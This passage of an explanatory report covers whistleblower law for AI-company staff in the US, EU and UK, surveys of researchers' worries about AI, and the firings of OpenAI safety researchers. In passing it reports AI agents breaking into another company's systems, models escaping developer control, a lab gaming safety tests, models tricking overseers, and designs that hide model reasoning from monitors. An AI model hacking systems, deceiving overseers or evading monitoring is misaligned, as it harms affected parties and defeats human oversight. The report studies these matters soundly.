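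They also asked which document would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook conflicted with its contracts. This matters because a policy is usually weaker than a contract. AIWI explains that internal policies generally create no rights that an employee can enforce, especially where the employment contract lets the company dismiss people at will. A company that breaks a promise in its own policy may be embarrassed but owe the employee nothing, so she usually needs a law to get a remedy.

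### US law and dangers that break no law

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and does not stop a private company from firing a critic. Whistleblower laws create exceptions, but each usually covers one industry or one type of wrongdoing. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found federal laws for workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety, but none written for AI.

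Employees of AI companies can sometimes use financial law to raise safety concerns. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the SEC and offers them rewards. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI argued that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company had made no such commitments, its staff couldn't make this argument, even if it built something just as dangerous.

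Sarbanes-Oxley now matters to more AI employees because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. An Anthropic employee may have a claim if the company punishes her for reporting that she thinks it deceived shareholders about a dangerous model. But she has no fraud to report if the company described the danger accurately and carried on anyway.

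State law has a similar gap. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that bar firings that violate public policy, but courts have required employees to identify a specific law that someone broke. California's general whistleblower law likewise protects reports of illegal acts.

Employees also worry about revealing trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability. Wilson and colleagues present this exemption as a way to warn the authorities without helping competitors. But it applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it may not help an employee who believes the company is acting legally.

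### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was an early exception to this pattern. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for warning of a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It also bars developers from using contracts, including confidentiality agreements, to prevent those employees from giving such warnings.

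The act protects only the few employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but an engineer who builds training software may not, even if she sees the same test results. The act does not protect contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

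To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. (She is also protected if she reports a breach of the act itself.) A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

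- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues object that this threshold of 50 deaths is too high. The criticism is fair for smaller accidents, but the threshold is hardly an obstacle for someone worried about human extinction. It may be harder to show that the danger is "specific" when it would come from a future model.

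The employee may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 has very similar provisions.

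Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it has no whistleblower section. Employees rely instead on the state's general labour law, which goes further than most. It protects a person who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal.

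The New York law applies in every industry and covers current and former employees and many independent contractors, whatever their job. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. An ordinary labour law may therefore protect a software engineer in New York better than a law written for frontier AI protects one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

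### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. OpenAI's policy for its European staff lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those covered. They can report inside the company or directly to the responsible authority. The EU's AI Office also has an encrypted channel for anonymous reports.

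The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. She can go public if she first reports the problem and neither the company nor the authorities take appropriate action in time. She can also do so at once if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. SB 53 has no comparable protection for going to the press.

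A European employee still has to connect her concern to a breach. This is easier than in most of the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. It is harder when the model is unreleased, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that it does not yet have a duty to breach.

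Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law is relevant. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 can protect a worker who discloses information that she reasonably believes shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if she can't identify a broken law. Telling her employer is the simplest route. If she goes to the press, she must meet further conditions to be protected, including that doing so was reasonable. A contract cannot take away the right to make a protected disclosure. A tribunal would still have to decide whether a forecast about a future model counted as information about a likely danger.

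### The federal bill

In May 2025 US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect employees who report illegal acts or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for danger for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

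The bill covers reports to the employer and to the government, but it would not create a general right to tell the press. It would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against protected reports and stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. An employee who won a retaliation claim could receive legal costs and double back pay.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the Act but warn that it could leave out outside evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. These evaluators may have seen more of a model's dangerous behaviour than most of the company's staff.

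The Senate referred the bill to its health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed no further action by June 2026. By then, twenty-two organisations had written to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. A draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against retaliation.

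In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described all of these as proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### One employee and four audiences

Suppose Lena works for a frontier AI company and believes that an unreleased model could escape human control and kill many people. The company has broken no law and has followed its own safety policy. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells.

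| What Lena does | California, if assessing such risks is part of her job | California, if it is not | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager | SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and catastrophic | Probably only company policy | State labour law protects her if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific |
| Tells a state official | SB 53 protects her if she goes to the attorney general | Probably only company policy | The same law protects her, usually after she has tried to tell her employer |
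| Tells a journalist | Neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law | The general whistleblower law does not help | State whistleblower law does not help |
| Signs a letter that reveals nothing confidential | Possibly state political-activity law, and federal labour law if the letter concerns working conditions | The same | Possibly federal labour law, if the letter concerns working conditions |

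"Protects" in this table means Lena could bring a claim after the company punished her. She might wait a long time for the result. Wilson and colleagues report that the federal agency that handles such complaints in aviation took nearly four years to investigate one from John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Her employer could also give another reason for dismissing her, which she would then have to contest.

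Talking to a journalist is Lena's riskiest option. If she shares test results, she probably breaks her confidentiality agreement, and her company can fire and sue her. If she says only that she is worried about advanced AI, she is at less risk of a lawsuit, but an at-will employer may still be free to fire her.

An open letter that reveals nothing confidential avoids the contract problem too. It may also bring Lena under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The act can cover appeals to the public, but it excludes supervisors, so it may not protect her if she leads a team and has real power over its members' jobs.

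Legal protection also depends on the letter's subject. In a 2004 case, *Waters of Orchard Park*, two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board decided that the act did not protect them, because the call concerned the patients' welfare and not the nurses' own working conditions. A company could make the same argument about a letter that warns only of human extinction. Lena would have a stronger case if the letter also asked for an end to retaliation and safe ways to raise concerns, as the insiders' 2024 letter did, because those demands concern how the company treats its staff.

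California's political-activity law could protect employees who sign a letter solely about extinction risk. It bars employers from controlling employees' political activities or threatening to fire them to make them abandon a political cause. The state's supreme court has interpreted "political activity" to include campaigning for a cause outside elections. A letter calling for AI regulation would fit that description fairly well, but one attacking the signer's own company over a particular product might look more like a workplace dispute.

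New York's equivalent is much narrower. It protects running for office, campaigning for a candidate and raising money for a candidate or party, but only outside working hours and away from the employer's premises. Signing an open letter about AI is none of these. In New York, Lena would have better protection if she took her warning to a state official than if she signed a public statement about extinction.

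## What surveys and interviews of AI workers found

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, published a survey of people who build AI. Mousicos reported that 82 percent of respondents had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and that 54 percent had done so more than once.

When the agency asked why people stayed quiet, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity. If only those who had stayed quiet answered, about a third of all respondents cited each fear.

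The survey question covered much more than safety, though the headline on Mousicos's article shortens the finding to 82 percent who "stay quiet on safety". The 82 percent would include both an engineer who once let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy and one who has hidden a fear of human extinction for years. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their own company overstated what its AI could do, a worry almost opposite to the fear of losing control of it.

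Even if the 82 percent is accurate, it doesn't show that AI companies are worse than other workplaces. Milliken and colleagues found a similar figure, 85 percent, when they interviewed employees elsewhere.

The agency also found that 72 percent would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Since 82 percent had kept quiet about something, at least 54 percent must have both kept quiet and supported a pause. This overlap suggests, but doesn't prove, a gap between what people believe and what they say at work, because a person could want a pause for fear of extinction and have kept quiet only about the inaccurate chatbot.

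The source is also a reason for caution. Public relations firms depend on press attention, and a striking survey is a good way to get it. A few months earlier, a Futurism reporter had discovered that Movchan Agency was pitching stories to journalists under the names of invented publicists. Its founder confirmed that 15 of the names were made up, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), and the agency's clients said they had not known. She said the practice was temporary and had begun only in the past few months, but Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reported that journalists had found such pitches dating from 2025 in their inboxes.

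None of this proves that the agency invented any answers. But relying on the 82 percent figure would require knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and where they worked. "AI workers" could mean researchers at Anthropic or people who add chatbots to shopping websites.

### Asking staff at frontier AI companies

AIWI and Coventry University designed a survey for frontier AI companies. Only employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta may take part. The questions cover which concerns staff are aware of, what stops people from raising them, how concerns are evaluated and which reporting channels exist. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Participants can also book a confidential interview. The university's ethics board approved the questions, and AIWI has promised a report.

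AIWI has to check that respondents are real insiders without identifying them. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for, so AIWI relies on where it recruits people, on trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and on checks for contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Cautious employees might notice this contradiction and decide not to take part.

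Worried employees also have more reason than others to accept an invitation from a whistleblower organisation, so the survey is better suited to finding out what stops them from speaking than to estimating how many there are.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many also said that deadlines, box-ticking compliance procedures and rewards for speed prevented them from adding safeguards they wanted. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

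None of the problems on the university's list is a severe AI risk. But the interviews suggest that an engineer who is free to describe a danger may still lack the authority or time to act on it.

The trade union United Tech & Allied Workers collected accounts from people across the British technology industry, including researchers at frontier AI companies. Its report, *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026* (2026), concluded that AI "rarely" removes work and more often redistributes and intensifies it. Participants in an inquiry into working conditions will naturally discuss workloads, so this conclusion is little evidence of how many of them fear a catastrophe.

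### What insiders said in confidence

Interviews from early 2024 dealt with severe risk much more directly. Gladstone AI, a company that had written a report on advanced AI for the US State Department, spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described what some of these employees had said privately.

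One of them worried that their company could not stop an AGI from escaping its control, even though the company thought it might build one soon. Another described what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety", which came from a desire not to slow down. Many technical staff privately thought their company's security would not stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its models. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices thought the company was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance.

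Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they did. This motive is nearly the opposite of staying quiet because speaking up seems useless. A researcher who thinks she can still change her manager's mind has a reason to raise her concerns only inside the company.

The Gladstone interviews are good evidence that some insiders feared a catastrophe and kept that fear from the public, but poor evidence of how many did. The 200 experts included people from outside the companies, and Harris called the project "a de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Colleagues without such concerns had less to contribute.

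In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

A reporter can check where unnamed sources work and compare their accounts. When more than two dozen people describe the same debates, it is reasonable to conclude that the debates are happening and that some of those involved want training to stop. The claim about "many employees" is harder to establish this way, because the two companies have thousands of employees between them, some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere, and alarmed people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The article contains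 no count of how many employees hold each view.

Mills's reporting also complicates the idea that severe AI risk is hard to raise inside these companies. Employees who argue with colleagues about whether to train another model are raising it in about the most fundamental way possible. They avoided giving a journalist their names, but they might have done the same if they were describing an unannounced product, because OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct whatever the subject. Their anonymity does not show whether they feared for their reputations or withheld their names only because they were breaking a rule.

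Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, he said that many people in the industry privately fear superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He could have heard such fears at both companies. But people tend to confide in those who agree with them, so a worried researcher may overestimate how common the worry is, and an isolated one may underestimate it.

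### Insiders who said it openly

By the autumn of 2026, several insiders were stating such fears under their own names. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collected some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

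Many more people signed a milder position. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026).

Ball was able to talk about severe risk while working at a frontier AI company in 2026, but he holds a senior post and thinking about the future of AI is part of his job. A junior engineer who works on data centres may find the subject harder to bring up. The 1,100 names are a minimum for the number of people in the industry willing to express some concern in public. The people who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the text.

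### What researchers say worries them

The alternative explanation for silence is that most people who work on AI are not especially worried about extinction. The strongest evidence for this is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a University College London study for which O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

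The team began with 43,325 papers on the preprint server arXiv and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. It analysed the answers of 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 replied to the open question. One researcher sorted a tenth of these replies into categories, and the team refined the categories before applying them to the rest.

| Main worry | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
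| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The 3 percent figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. A reply about whether AI would act in line with human interests went under "alignment and control", and a fear that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic could have gone under "malicious use". But adding all of "alignment and control" would bring the total to 7 percent at most. One respondent in the "malicious use" category took care to explain that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue.

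These researchers had little obvious reason to hide a fear of extinction from a university, since their managers were not present, though some may have thought it would sound foolish. The result therefore suggests that extinction really was not the main worry for most of them.

The survey is a weaker guide to frontier AI companies. Seventy-seven percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest were in industry and the public sector. The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the 4,260 whose answers they analysed were about 4 percent of those invited. People with strong views about extinction may have been more or less likely than others to answer.

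The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At the time, 54 percent of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who believes that has a reason not to bring up losing control of AGI at work, and an open letter would make her more willing to do so only if it changed her mind.

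### Why other surveys found much more concern

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This looks like a large shift in opinion compared with the 3 percent from University College London, and some researchers probably did change their minds. Between the summer of 2024 and November 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, and an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased model.

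But the two surveys asked about different things. A researcher can support a slowdown because of job losses, cyberattacks or extinction, and "slowing or stopping" includes both people who want a little more time for testing and people who want the work to end. The same researcher could have named misinformation as her main worry in the University College London survey and still have supported a slowdown.

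In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in major journals. It asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

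These answers came a year before the calmer ones that University College London collected, so growing alarm over time cannot explain the difference. The two groups recruited researchers in different ways, which may explain some of it, but their questions probably explain more. For example, a researcher might think that AI will almost certainly flood the world with false information and has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If a survey asks what worries her most, she may name misinformation because she can already see it happening, and she will be counted as unconcerned about extinction. A survey that asks her for the probability of extinction will count her as concerned, because she will answer 10 percent.

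O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced the survey's wording. AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers that had supported campaigns on existential risk.

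Both criticisms are reasonable, and a question that mentions extinction will certainly prompt some people to take it more seriously. But asking for a single main worry hides whatever a person would have ranked second. O'Donovan and colleagues also have a position in the debate, and present their 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks.

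Many researchers may see both large benefits and large dangers in AI. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, Bao and colleagues found that 40.9 percent of 2,352 AI scientists held both views. Such people could sincerely tell a colleague that they are excited about AI and tell a pollster that it might end in disaster.

### Two companies with the same amount of silence

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, 900 of whom have never mentioned extinction to a manager. At the first company, 100 people are worried and all of them have told their managers. At the second, 800 are worried but only 100 have told their managers.

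| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who have never raised extinction with a manager | 900 | 900 |
| Employees worried about extinction | 100 | 800 |
| Worried employees who have never raised it with a manager | 0 | 700 |
| Share of worried employees who have kept quiet | 0% | 87.5% |

These companies would look the same in a survey that asked only about silence. Asking only about belief would show that far more people are worried at the second company, but not that most of them keep it to themselves. Combining a survey of silence from one group with a survey of belief from another would not show this either, because the worried people in one group may be nothing like the silent people in the other. None of the published results from Movchan Agency, University College London, AI Impacts and the University of Manchester cover both belief and silence in the same people.

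University researchers in 2024 were probably more like the first company. Few of them considered extinction their main worry, so most of those who never mentioned it were probably not hiding anything. It is harder to say which of the two companies Anthropic and OpenAI resembled in late 2026. Many of their staff were worried enough to sign a public call, argue with colleagues or talk to a reporter. Some worried employees probably did none of these things, but nobody has counted them.

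### A survey that could measure the gap

A survey that asked the same people what they believe about severe AI risk and what they say about it would also need to reach employees who have no interest in the subject. The best way would be for a frontier AI company to give an independent university a full list of its employees and contractors, including those who had recently left. The university would then invite a random selection of them and never show the company any individual's answers.

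The order of the questions would matter, because mentioning extinction early could influence the later answers. One workable order is this:

1. What worries you most about the technology your company builds?
2. How likely is it that AI will cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction by 2050? (People could give a range or say that they have no view.)
3. What share of your colleagues do you think would put that chance at 10 percent or more?
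4. In the past year, have you raised this risk with a colleague, a manager, the board, a regulator, a journalist or the public?
5. For each of these that you did not tell, did you want to, and what stopped you?
6. Have you wanted to object to an unrealistic launch date in the past year, and did you tell your manager?

Suppose 1,000 employees answer a survey and 400 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Of these worried employees, 160 have told a manager about their concern, and 140 saw no need to, perhaps because the manager already knew or because they preferred to raise it with someone else. The remaining 100, a quarter of the worried employees, wanted to tell a manager but did not.

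The question about launch dates provides a comparison. If only 5 percent of the people who wanted to object to a launch date kept quiet, severe risk is harder to raise than an ordinary disagreement, and the reasons people gave would help explain why.

Employees' guesses about their colleagues' views would show whether a letter could tell them anything new. In this example, 40 percent of staff put the chance at 10 percent or more. If employees guessed on average that only 15 percent did, a letter could correct them, much as the researchers in Riyadh corrected the men's guesses, but there would be little to correct if the average guess were already 40 percent. Running the survey shortly before and after an open letter would show whether the guesses had changed and whether more of the worried employees had started to speak up. Comparing staff who had seen the letter with staff who had not would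 help separate its effect from that of other news.

Some employees might not trust even a university with honest answers. Survey researchers can address this with a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and give the first group four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than three years". The second group gets the same four and a fifth: "I think AI could kill most people, and I have kept that from my manager." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the fifth statement is true of about 20 percent of staff. The researchers cannot tell whether it is true of any one person in the second group, unless that person answers zero or five.

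The method is imprecise. With 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the true figure could plausibly be from 8 to 32 percent. A reliable estimate would require thousands of participants, probably from several companies.

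## What happened to people who spoke up

No survey has yet counted the insiders who keep quiet about severe AI risk, but there are individual cases of people who spoke up. OpenAI has fired several employees who had raised concerns, but gave other reasons for the firings. At Anthropic, senior staff publicly agreed with a departing colleague who had attacked the company, and news reports of the episode mention no penalty.

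When a company dismisses an employee who has criticised it, it is hard to tell from outside whether she lost her job for the criticism, for breaking a rule, or for both.

### Four questions for a claim of retaliation

Four questions help to sort out what is known about a case:

1. What did the person say, and to whom?
2. Did the people who punished her know about it?
3. What happened to her next, and how soon?
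4. What other explanation does the employer give?

US courts apply much the same test when an employee sues under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. She must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the report.

The fourth question is usually the hardest, because an employer's explanation can be true but incomplete. For example, ten researchers might break a rule against discussing unreleased models with outsiders, and the company might fire only the three who had criticised its safety work. The three did break the rule, but that doesn't explain why the other seven kept their jobs. If the company had fired all ten, the criticism probably made no difference. This comparison requires personnel records, which companies rarely publish.

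### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

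Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

He gave a fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning, and that when it later fired him over the other document, it told him the memo was the reason he was fired instead of warned again. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

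If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, managers knew about the memo and had already punished him for it, which makes retaliation plausible. But the most important evidence, what OpenAI told him when it fired him, comes only from him. A third possible explanation is that OpenAI fired him for being an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* places the dismissals in the aftermath of that power struggle.

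Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI vice president in charge of product policy, opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, an issue that did not involve severe AI risk. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the company fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

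OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner concerned something he had told other people, while its stated reason for firing Beiermeister was unrelated to her views on the product. The allegation against her could justify firing even an executive who had never objected to anything, but it would have been a convenient pretext if it were false. An outsider would need to see the complaint, the evidence for it and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who supported the product to judge which it was.

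### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. This is the best documented of the dismissals because both sides have commented on it publicly.

All three had jobs in which disagreement over safety was likely. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing the Frontier petition popularised. Balesni worked on detecting misaligned behaviour in models and was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable.

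Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. A model is harder to monitor if its design hides more of this reasoning. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on this problem before joining OpenAI.

In September The Information reported that OpenAI was using a new design that supposedly made models harder to monitor. Free Press Journal, relaying an account in The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. The company suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

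Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' chats with Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Someone leaking secrets has an obvious reason to use that setting, but so does anyone worried about a stolen phone. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers, making both the accusation and the defence harder to prove.

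OpenAI had reason to worry about security that autumn. A few weeks before the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room was arrested. This does not implicate the three researchers, but a company might become much stricter about information after such an incident even if it were not hostile to safety work.

#### The researchers' account

A week after their dismissal, the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the article and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive to leak, because the article had undermined their own work on limiting designs that are hard to monitor.

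Their other defences differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, the company was still developing its policies during the work, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni was in contact with people outside the company about the proposed limits on unmonitorable models. According to the letter, this work was coordinated with board members and senior executives, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI stopped trusting him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

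According to Wang, an executive had given her access to an inbox so she could help with recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also mention a rumour that someone had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

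#### OpenAI's account

On the day of the dismissals, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct.

OpenAI answered the researchers' letter with a public statement and an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the public statement, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not give a more specific reason (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3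 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three and then fired them. Korbak and Balesni acknowledge that they communicated with people outside the company about safety, and Wang acknowledges that she opened an email meant for someone else. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the firings.

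#### Applying the four questions

Two of the researchers had spoken to outsiders about safety, and The Wall Street Journal reports that all three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems open to scrutiny. The company knew about at least part of this, since it had assigned Korbak to talk to METR. The dismissals came within weeks of the phone inspections. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the company's explanation.

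Several things count in OpenAI's favour. The inquiry began with a suspected leak, which a company would probably investigate whoever it suspected. OpenAI reportedly questioned the researchers and examined evidence before firing them. An employee who sincerely cares about safety can still mishandle a confidential document.

OpenAI has not said which information each person mishandled, who received it or which rule that broke. The letter describes rules that were still changing, but the company calls its policies clear. Publishing the relevant policy and the date it took effect could help settle this disagreement without revealing model secrets.

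The reasons Korbak and Balesni say they were given are also awkward for OpenAI. An employee who talks to an outside safety organisation may be raising a concern, even if the employer sees the conversation as mishandling information. If OpenAI fired Balesni for talking too much to such organisations, its claim that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out is true only in a narrow sense.

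The explanation may also be right about one researcher and wrong about another. Opening an executive's email is very different from negotiating with other companies over how to monitor AI. OpenAI's public statements treat the three researchers together, which makes each case harder to judge.

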